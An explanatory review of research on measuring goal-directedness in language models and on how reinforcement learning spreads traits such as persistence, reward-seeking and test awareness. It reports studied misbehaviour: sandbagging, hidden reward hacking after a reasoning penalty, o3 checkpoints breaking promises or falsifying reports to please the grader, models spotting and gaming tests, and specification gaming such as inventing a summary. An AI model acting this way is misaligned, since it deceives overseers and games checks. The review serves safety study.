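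A single score can also combine failures that training affects differently. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) separates four: choosing the wrong local target, missing relevant information, letting an obstacle displace the main goal (low goal stability), and not checking the result. Of these, low goal stability best supports an argument against long-term scheming. A model that keeps to its goal but never checks its work could get the same overall score as one with low goal stability, but pose a very different risk.

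### Whether there is anything objective to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods measures an objective property of a system. When a mouse walks to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, any food, or keeping the cheese from another mouse. All of these predict the same walk. The tester has to choose one, and a different choice could change the score.

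Goal-directedness is harder to measure when agents react to each other. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Formal models of this mutual guessing quickly become too large to compute. A measure can avoid the problem by treating the rest of the world as passive, but a scheming model reacts to what its overseers might do.

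Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves this, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' raw weights to a classifier. The classifier identified which task a network had learned no better than chance.

That experiment is weak evidence against probing a language model. It compared the stored weights of separately trained networks, which can hold similar solutions in very different arrangements. A probe usually reads the activity of one model while it runs, and a newer study had much more success that way. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct multi-step programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current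 position, that carried a description of the next step.

The researchers could correctly describe the next step from those heads over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. To test whether such information controlled the model's behaviour, they gave a larger set of 250 heads the job description from a different prompt, while the rest of the model received the original. The model then switched to the other prompt's next step in about 94% of cases, even when that prompt specified a different programming language.

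At least in this narrow setting, a goal corresponds to something inside the model that researchers can find and change. This result doesn't settle which description of a goal is correct, since the researchers wrote the list of steps themselves. It also doesn't show that the model is persistent in the ordinary sense, and Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when unexpected obstacles arise.

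A safety argument can rest on a prediction, for example that a model will abandon a ten-hour task after a few setbacks, without identifying the one true description of a goal. Testers can fix the goal and the scoring rule before they see any results. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in this way, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings. Their objection is a more serious problem for a claim that a model is below the level of goal-directedness required for scheming, because a developer who can choose the description of the goal after the test could probably find one that gives a low score.

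### Given goals and held goals

In nearly all these experiments on language models, the researchers supplied the goal, whereas a scheming model would be pursuing one of its own.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain how a goal from training could distort the score. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, it has a reason not to measure a block twenty times. The test would then record weak pursuit of the assigned goal, even though the model was successfully pursuing another one. People do something similar when they save energy on a task someone else has set them.

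*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an earlier interim report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), contains a likely example. It tested models on negotiating purchases and running a simulated business for profit. GPT-4o generally did better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the business simulation it did badly only when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values. The researchers suggest that its training to avoid harm made it unwilling to maximise profit by any means. That reluctance was desirable, but a dangerous competing commitment would lower a profit-based score in the same way.

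A reader commenting on the report called this reasonable to investigate but doubted that it should be a priority for research on deception. The reader argued that the tests mostly show how well a model pursues a goal given in a prompt, whereas worries about deception concern goals that a model acquires in training. The reader wanted to know whether ordinary trained models have goals at all, how they handle conflicts between goals, and how far into the future they intend their actions to have effects.

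In their reply, Arike and colleagues agreed that the situation was artificial because they provided the goal. They thought that identifying a model's own goals would be hard and less relevant to the threat that most concerned them, which was that models would become more goal-directed as they grew larger and then underwent reinforcement learning on long tasks. They also expected that a capable model with its own goals would pursue prompted goals well, since developers train models to follow instructions. They wrote that their tests would have a major limitation if this expectation was wrong.

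A safety case depends on this expectation, but it is least secure for the models that matter most, because a model that is hiding a goal may have a reason to look lazy or confused. According to *GDM paper*, an online comment on Everitt and colleagues' work, an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A low score could therefore support the claim that a model cannot scheme or be a result of its scheming, and a developer needs other evidence to tell which. Tests of reward-seeking face a similar problem.

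The work on attention heads gives some support to both sides. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model kept returning to the job description in the prompt, comparing it with the work already done and choosing what remained, rather than carrying its goal forward from one word to the next. A hidden goal would normally have no such description, so a model that depended on this process might have more trouble sustaining a hidden goal than an assigned one. It could get around this by writing the goal down in its reasoning or notes, but an overseer might see it there.

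But the same heads reflected tendencies that no prompt had stated. A related model had become broadly misaligned after training to give risky financial advice. A user told it that she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do. Before the model began its answer, the heads indicated that it was about to advise drastic action. This was one of a few selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works. It also doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan, but it does suggest that training can give a model a direction without any instructions in the prompt.

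MacDermott and colleagues' method could in principle look for a goal that nobody assigned, because one version searches over many possible goals and keeps the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. But the tester still has to choose what to measure. If a model's goal involves something the tester left out, its score may be misleadingly low. If the tester includes the model's own outputs, any fully predictable model gets the maximum score, because its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness rather than as evidence that a model has no goals.

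### What breaks a comparison between checkpoints

To find out whether training has undermined a safety argument, a developer would want to run the same test on an early and a late checkpoint. The GD score could miss an increase in goal-directedness between them, even if the goal in the prompt is an acceptable substitute for a hidden one. Full use of capability gives a score of 1, and *GDM paper* reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, while even GPT-4 scored over 70%. A checkpoint at 0.97 has almost no room to rise, even if further training teaches it to work for days without stopping.

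Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fell short, but the online comment's point that the best ones had little room to improve matters more for a safety case. If a model already uses nearly all its ability on the test, the developer cannot use that test to argue that its goal-directedness is low.

Harder and longer tasks would leave more room, but they are difficult to score. The block tasks usually end within about 100 steps, and the researchers excluded runs that did not finish in a reasonable number, which happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. On a longer task, the same rule could remove the runs in which a model drifted from the task, which are the ones a developer needs to count. The GD score also requires predicting how well a model would do on the whole task from its skill at each part. That is possible for a tower of five blocks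 but difficult for a 12-hour research project.

A model that repeats an action because of a fault can also look persistent. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop, measuring the same block again and again. Everitt and colleagues therefore reported the median number of measurements, because a few endless loops would have inflated the mean. If training removed the loops, a count that treated every repeat as persistence would fall even though the model had become more purposeful.

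Low effort on the subtasks also distorts the score. The method estimates a model's ability from its performance on these short tasks, assuming that it makes close to its full effort on them. If an early checkpoint doesn't, testers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a GD score. Training that increases its effort on short tasks first would then lower the score, even though the model was applying more of its ability.

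The original set-up also failed with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act. Everitt and colleagues found that these models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to produce such models, so the test could fail on the checkpoints a developer most wants to examine. A new interface might fix this, but the developer would have to retest the earlier checkpoints with it.

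Some testers judge a model's intentions from what it writes, and training can change the writing more than the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case that Google found in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

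If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A tester who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would therefore have recorded a decrease. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

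The run measured reward hacking rather than goal-directedness, but the same distortion could affect any test that relies on a model's stated reasons. If training discourages a model from writing about a goal, a later checkpoint may appear less committed to that goal while pursuing it just as hard. Measuring what the model does, such as how many measurements it takes or how many hours it works before giving up, avoids this particular error.

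## Why outcome-based training can spread a trait, and at what speed

Persistence after a setback is a convenient trait to track through training because it is fairly easy to see in a record of a model's actions. Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times, and each time its first fix breaks something else. In seven attempts it reports the problem and stops. In the eighth it reads the error message, undoes the change and tries another fix, which passes the tests. Training then reinforces continuing after the error, even though the grader only ran the tests.

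A single update also reinforces whatever else the attempt contained, such as a habit of naming variables after fruit. Over thousands of attempts, fruit names will appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates that strengthen the habit and those that weaken it will roughly cancel. Persistence appears more often in successes, so the updates strengthen it over time.

Longer tasks can make persistence more valuable. Suppose every ten steps carry a 20% chance of a setback. One model fails whenever this happens, while a second keeps trying and recovers three times out of four. On a ten-step task, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 95%, a gap of 15 percentage points. On a 150-step task, a length some attempts reached in the Maco-RL screening runs, the first succeeds 3.5% of the time and the second 46%, a gap of 43 points.

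The gap does not keep growing as tasks get longer. At 600 steps, the first model almost never succeeds and the second succeeds less than 5% of the time. Eight persistent attempts at the same task would all fail about two times in three, and the training algorithm would then have no success to compare with the failures. In this example, training reinforces persistence most on tasks that are long enough to contain several setbacks but short enough to finish.

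A model is also less likely to persist through every setback in a long task. If it carries on after 10% of setbacks and each decision is independent, it will persist through three in a row only 0.1% of the time. Developers can make persistence easier to discover during training by starting with shorter tasks or giving partial credit.

### When persistence does not pay

Training neither rewards nor penalises persistence if the tasks contain no setbacks, if the setbacks are impossible to recover from, or if the grader gives the same score either way. It can also discourage persistence. Suppose carrying on raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% but takes 40 extra steps. If success earns 1 point and each step carries a penalty of 0.005, persistence gains 0.30 points on average and loses 0.20, so training reinforces it. If the penalty is 0.01 per step, persistence loses 0.40 and training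 reinforces giving up. A time limit has a similar effect if the extra steps exceed it.

A developer can also penalise a trait directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an attempt shows an unwanted trait. Few developers would want to penalise persistence in general, but they might penalise persistence that works around a security block. The penalty depends on a detector that recognises the trait, and Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning illustrates the risk when a model can avoid detection by mentioning less.

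The online discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* includes a more general version of this disagreement. One participant argues that training rewards outcomes and so strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them. Another replies that developers choose what to reward, and could also base the reward on how the model achieves an outcome. Both seem right, but the reply helps only developers who do this.

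### A simple equation for the speed

The simplest model of a spreading trait has one equation:

dp/dt = s·p(1−p)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the trait, t is the number of training steps, and s is the strength of selection. The trait spreads slowly when p is near 0, because there are few examples to reinforce, and when p is near 1, because few attempts still lack it.

The equation is easier to use with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which rise by exactly s per step. With s = 0.05, each step multiplies the odds by about 1.05. Raising p from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 50% (even odds) takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 steps. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 88 steps, even though the increase is 80 percentage points rather than 49, because the two changes are almost equal in log-odds.

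Plain policy-gradient training, the basic method of making rewarded behaviour more likely, starts more slowly than this. The research group Geodesic shows why in a toy model where each behaviour has an adjustable number, and raising that number makes the behaviour more likely. Each number's update is the behaviour's probability times its advantage, which is how much better than average it scores. A rare behaviour therefore gets a small update even if it works very well.

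With only two behaviours, this makes the log-odds rise in proportion to p(1−p) instead of at a constant rate. The table compares the two models when the log-odds in both rise by 0.05 per step at p = 50%.

| Change in the trait's rate | Steps with constant selection | Steps with plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 50% | 138 | 5,064 |
| 1% to 50% | 92 | 541 |
| 10% to 90% | 88 | 133 |

The models give similar estimates of how fast a trait spreads once it is common, but they differ by a factor of almost 40 for a trait that starts at one attempt in a thousand. In the plain policy-gradient model, a trait takes 541 steps to go from 1% to 50% of attempts, and about 475 of those steps pass before it reaches 10%.

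The shorter times depend on an update changing the log-odds by the same amount however rare the trait is. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that only some policy-gradient methods follow equations of this kind. Language models fit neither column exactly, because their behaviours share the same weights. Practice at recovering from a failed database query might make a model more persistent with spreadsheets, where it had hardly ever persisted before.

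Both models also assume the trait's advantage stays fixed, which is doubtful over a long training run. Persistence will bring less extra reward if the agent learns to make fewer mistakes, because it will meet fewer setbacks, and more if the agent gets better at recovering from them. Real training also uses a limited sample of attempts. When a trait has a rate of 1%, fewer than 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one example of it, so luck strongly affects the early steps.

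### Measuring selection instead of assuming it

Soubki and colleagues avoid having to guess s. They derive an exact expression for how the average level of any trait changes in one training step, and it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, trait) + average of (ω × change in trait score)

ω is an attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term, the covariance between ω and the trait, is positive when the update tends to make attempts with the trait more likely. The second term matters when the same attempt would get a different trait score after the update, which can happen if the trait is a pattern inside the model. It is zero if testers judge persistence from a fixed transcript.

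For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1−p) multiplied by the difference in average ω between attempts with and without the trait. The simple selection equation has the same form. Suppose 10% of attempts show persistence, and one update makes those attempts 4.5% more likely on average and all others 0.5% less likely. The difference is 0.05, so the rate of persistence rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045, from 10% to 10.45%.

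Outcome-based training can spread a trait that the grader does not directly reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and tested it on sycophancy in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, which was another person's suggested answer. The grader rewarded only correct answers, but the researchers varied how often the hints were correct during training. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Wrong hints ended up having almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints.

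The same reward produced either a very sycophantic model or one that ignored bad advice, depending on the training tasks. A hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess among four options, so a model gains nothing by following it. The experiment did not measure persistence, but persistence might similarly depend on how often a second try works in the training tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. These changes levelled off by about steps 3 to 5, while the model's accuracy kept improving. A tester who compared only steps 5 and 20 would have found almost no change in these features and could have concluded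 that training did not affect them.

The Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes in those features. This is limited evidence about future changes, because the equation is true by definition and the match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate its terms from samples. Calculating ω also requires both the old model and the new one. Soubki and colleagues accordingly describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

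### Trait Selection Decomposition and varied training

To forecast a trait, a developer would need to know what makes the covariance large or small. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies which training pressures make some traits more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, so that people can compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly verbal. The researchers checked it on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

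For some intuition about this prediction, suppose a developer can run only 10,000 attempts. If they all use one environment, a trick that works only there has up to 10,000 chances to improve. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one has at most 100 chances, while a strategy that works in all of them still has up to 10,000.

An earlier online post, *Physics of RL*, turns a similar idea into equations. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, so that the model's expected reward in an environment is:

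p × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1−p) × (average reward otherwise)

Training can change the probability p and both averages. At first, thinking about the grader may earn more reward than using the model's ordinary skills, so reward-seeking spreads. But those skills also improve, and if they catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, its advantage disappears. With more environments, the ordinary skills have to catch up in each one separately, unless they transfer well.

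The post finds that more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. To illustrate with made-up numbers (the real slope is unknown), if ten times as many environments made up for a starting rate 100 times lower, another tenfold increase would make up for another factor of 100. A low rate before training would then offer less protection to a developer who trains on thousands of kinds of task than to one who trains on ten.

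These scaling laws come from simulation and rest on the generous assumptions that reward-seeking earns more reward on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic and recommends testing them on simple language models built for the purpose. In a real model, thinking about the grader would also use up reasoning that the model could apply to the task.

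Persistence seems likely to help across environments, unlike knowing the quirks of one testing tool. Trying another approach after an error is useful when writing programs, editing spreadsheets and searching the web. This is an extrapolation from models of reward-seeking, but if it is right, adding more kinds of long tasks could make a model more persistent even if the developer spends no more on training.

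### How starting tendencies grow

Training often does not determine why a model persists. One model might keep trying in order to finish the user's job, and another in order to satisfy the grader. If both get the same score, the reward does not favour either motive. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions, and says selection can increase or reduce that influence. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that highly rewarding a behaviour increases both the model's skill at it and the motivation behind it, and that both effects spread to similar tasks.

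Geodesic proves that in its policy-gradient model, when two motives are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Both have the same advantage, but the more common one gets larger updates because it appears more often. Under constant selection, the ratio between them would stay the same.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model starts with the first motive in 20% of attempts, the second in 10%, and a behaviour that scores worse in the remaining 70%. By the time the worse behaviour has fallen to 1%, constant selection would give 66% and 33%, while Geodesic's update rule gives about 92% and 7%. The first motive's lead has grown from two to one to more than fourteen to one, although both motives earned the same scores. Tests on the training tasks would not show which motive had become more common, because both produce the same behaviour there, but they might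 produce very different behaviour elsewhere.

Chance can also decide which behaviour comes to dominate. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same point ended with different mixtures of behaviours, depending on which behaviour they happened to sample early. The final mixtures varied less with more attempts per step and smaller updates. If large training runs behave this way, safety test results for one model may not apply to a second model trained the same way but with a different random seed.

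A behaviour that earns more reward can eventually overtake one that was more common at the start of training. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly. As its honest performance approaches the 80% limit, further training moves it towards cheating. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run would look reassuring but would be a poor guide to how the model behaves at the end of training.

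Geodesic stresses that its toy models, which simulate three possible behaviours on one task, do not prove that language models behave like this. But it cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) used imitation training to give models a mixture of habits and found that reinforcement learning changed the mixture in a similar way. Those habits were artificial, though, and a model's own motives may not be as distinct from one another.

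### Whether predictable weights make behaviour predictable

Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in a regular way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted models' weights before training from their weights afterwards, then split each table of differences into simple patterns, ordered by size. Rescaling the largest pattern and adding only that to the original model recovered an average of 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Imitation training did not produce this result.

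The largest pattern also moved along a nearly straight path. A straight-line fit had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 would be perfect, and forecasts from early checkpoints had an average error of less than 5%. The researchers used such forecasts to skip part of training, reaching over 96% of the final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster. The fit was worse in some parts of the models, especially the attention components.

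Behaviour can change nonlinearly even when the weights move in a straight line. For example, if a trait's log-odds rise by 0.05 per step from a starting rate of 0.1%, the rate is 0.7% after 40 steps, 5% after 80, 29% after 120 and 75% after 160. A linear extrapolation from the rates at steps 0 and 40 would predict less than 3% at step 160.

Cai, Cao and colleagues also chose their pattern for its effect on reasoning accuracy, so they could have discarded a change in persistence or honesty that hardly affected accuracy. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked in their experiment stopped changing while accuracy continued to rise.

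A safety team could still use early checkpoints to forecast a model's later weights, then run persistence tests on the forecast model before the real one reaches that point. The team would first have to check, on an earlier run, that the forecast model behaves like the real one in those tests, because matching its maths accuracy is not enough. A new kind of task partway through training could also change how the weights move and make the forecast inaccurate.

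### What testers should see, and what would refute the theory

If selection spreads persistence, the share of attempts that show it should rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. When the share is 1%, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no examples, so the share could double several times before testers had good evidence of a change. Plotting log-odds instead of percentages would make steady growth easier to recognise, provided testers run enough attempts to estimate small rates.

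A plateau is harder to interpret, because the trait may have spread to nearly every attempt or may have stopped bringing extra reward, for example because the model no longer runs into setbacks. In the second case, harder tasks could make the trait start spreading again. The theory also predicts that the same training will produce different results depending on the trait's starting rate and the mixture of tasks, so one developer's curve is only a limited guide to another developer's model.

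Such a test could disprove the claims about what drives selection, but not the Price equation itself, which holds for any change in a trait. If persistent attempts repeatedly earned more reward, with no extra penalty, but persistence fell on those same tasks, reward would be a poor guide to which traits spread. Researchers could also train copies of one model by imitation to persist after 1%, 10% and 30% of setbacks, and then give them identical training. If the copies reached 50% at the same time, the theory would be wrong about the effect of starting rates. Geodesic proposes a similar experiment with a harmless habit, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", to see whether it survives training that neither rewards nor punishes it.

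Varying the number of training environments while holding compute fixed would test the prediction made by Apollo Research and its co-authors. If persistence and reward-seeking both help across environments, both should grow more in runs with more environments. Equal growth in all runs, or growth only in runs with few environments, would be strong evidence against the prediction.

A selection model would also fail to predict a trait that appeared suddenly, with no earlier examples. In Soubki and colleagues' toy simulation, a trait can never grow if no available action displays it. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies. A model might already retry commands, check results and keep notes, but never do all three in one attempt. Its measured rate of long-term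 persistence would then be zero. If training combined the three skills, a selection model that started from that rate would wrongly predict that it would stay at zero.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the rise in reward-seeking reported for o3 in the open model Olmo 3, and did not find it. This could mean that reward-seeking started out too rare in Olmo, that Olmo's training was not varied enough, or that the theory is wrong. Someone can always pick one of the first two explanations afterwards to defend the theory, so a null result is informative only if researchers have already measured the starting rate and the trait's advantage on the training tasks, and written down how much growth they expect.

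## What changed within single training runs

Measuring how fast training raises goal-directedness requires GD scores from several checkpoints of one long agentic run, and the amount of training between them. The closest studies do not report GD scores, but they track related traits, such as whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader or behaves differently when nobody is watching. Either trait could change a great deal in a model that still gives up on a ten-hour task after one hour.

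### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's o3 run

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues changed what copies of a model believed about the grader and checked whether the copies' behaviour changed to match.

Each copy of the model received extra training on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. A model is reward-seeking if its copies tend to use whichever style they believe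 the grader rewards.

The documents need to describe a conflict between the two parties. If they described only the grader's taste, a well-meaning copy might conclude that users shared it. As OpenAI notes in its account of the study, the documents might also just make list comprehensions more salient. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because the beliefs are false and often implausible. If a capable model read in a prompt that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, it might disbelieve the claim or suspect a test.

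The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. On average, copies of later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

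The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on agentic programming exercises. The agentic exercises resemble the long tasks a developer would worry about more than short Python problems do, so the average may overstate the change where it matters most. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the rise was weaker there, but they suggest that the copies may have recalled the documents less often.

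Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding job. The documents for this test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and in 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

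These figures can be roughly scored with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a goal predicts behavior with how well a coin toss does. Suppose an observer predicted that the model would always do what it believed the grader rewarded. For the early checkpoint, the observer would be right 40% of the time in one condition and 76% in the other, or 58% on average. For the late checkpoint, the average would be 89%. The score rises from about 0.01 to 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.69.

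By that measure, the late checkpoint was much more directed towards pleasing the grader in this task. But the calculation covers one choice in a short task, so it does not show that the model would pursue a goal for longer. It also cannot separate pleasing the grader from defying OpenAI's leadership, because the documents always put the grader and the leadership in opposition. The coding-style tests make defiance a less likely explanation, since later checkpoints also favoured the grader over users and the invented law.

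A similar trend could appear even if o3's preference for the grader never changed. Later checkpoints might learn the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. Either would magnify an existing preference for the grader, and would leave the other pairings flat if the model had no strong preference among the other parties. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change.

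The paper's main text places the checkpoints between "early" and "late" in the run but doesn't say how many training steps or how much compute separated them. The results therefore show the direction of the change but not how fast it happened. The gap could have opened over a few days of training or over months.

Models can also game such tests. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. GPT-5.5 recognised the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. All three would score as less reward-seeking, although at least the first was reasoning about how to please a grader. If the score falls at later checkpoints, the model may therefore have become either less reward-seeking or better at recognising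 the test.

Implanting the beliefs through training reduces this problem, and the researchers found no clear case of a copy doubting them. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that a belief was implanted and suppress the behaviour that would reveal their preferences.

Results from two further models suggest that the speed of the change depends heavily on which model a developer trains. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train open models on coding tasks with editable unit tests, and both learned to edit them. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's use of list comprehensions followed the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points and 15. The documents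 described OpenAI's leadership and OpenAI's grader, which may mean less to Kimi K2.5 because another company made it, so the test could account for part of the difference between the two models.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding from another developer, Anthropic, that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model score well, as an account based on selection would predict.

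### The attempted replication on Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from one run of one model, whose checkpoints are not public. In a project for a training course, vigji tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 but did not succeed. The project used Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

One possible reason is that the "before" checkpoint had already picked up habits from reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 learned to reason by imitating QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had both gone through reinforcement learning. If those models' answers contained any reasoning about graders, Olmo could have learned it then, and a comparison that began after that stage would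 miss any resulting increase in such reasoning.

Another difference is that Olmo 3's reasoning models were not trained to use tools, so they had little practice at the agentic tasks where a model can look for the grading script or read the tests. No one has shown that tool use causes reward-seeking, but a model that only answers questions has fewer ways to increase its reward by thinking about its grader.

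The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up. They retrained all of o3's weights, while vigji published adapters, which are small sets of added weights. That difference probably doesn't explain vigji's result on its own, because Højmark and colleagues also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and still found a strong effect.

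The Olmo result counts against the claim that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes models more reward-seeking. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that such training made o3 more reward-seeking. Anyone can check the result, because vigji released the code, documents and outputs.

Other traits did change in the same model family. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that Olmo exploited loopholes 32% more often after preference training and reinforcement learning than before. A model can exploit loopholes without being reward-seeking, and a reward-seeking model can also decline to exploit them. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could write code to pass the tests without solving the problem, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, thinks that current models are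 "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the Olmo result does not support this view.

Olmo also provides a rare measurement in calendar time. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, by researchers at Goodfire and UK AISI, compares Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which has had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning but is otherwise the same. The later model was roughly twice as likely to mention that it might be in a test. This matters to a safety case because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it.

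Earlier stages had pushed the same trait in both directions. Mentions of testing were at about 1% during pre-training and rose substantially with imitation training. They collapsed when the model was trained on preferred and rejected answers, then rose again with reinforcement learning. The doubling is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation. A rate of 10% that doubled every three weeks would pass 100% in less than 12 weeks, so the doubling would have to stop before then, and a different kind of training could reverse the trend sooner. The measurement also counts only what models write, so part of the change could be in how openly they mention their suspicions.

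### Loopholes before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, including the Olmo pair, on specification gaming, which is largely another name for reward hacking. In the other three pairs, developers had used reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model: DeepSeek V3 into R1, Mistral Medium 3 into Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B into QwQ-32B.

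The researchers wrote eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, the model has to complete several tasks described in text files, but one file is empty. A scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can score well by inventing a summary of an article that does not exist. In another, a customer service agent can protect its rating by withholding the feedback link from rude customers.

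All four later models exploited loopholes more often than their predecessors, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For a model that had exploited loopholes in 10% of runs, that would mean a rise to between about 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Much of the training had involved coding, so the behavior may have increased most on tasks that resembled the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect that larger increases could appear elsewhere as developers extend reinforcement learning to general agentic work.

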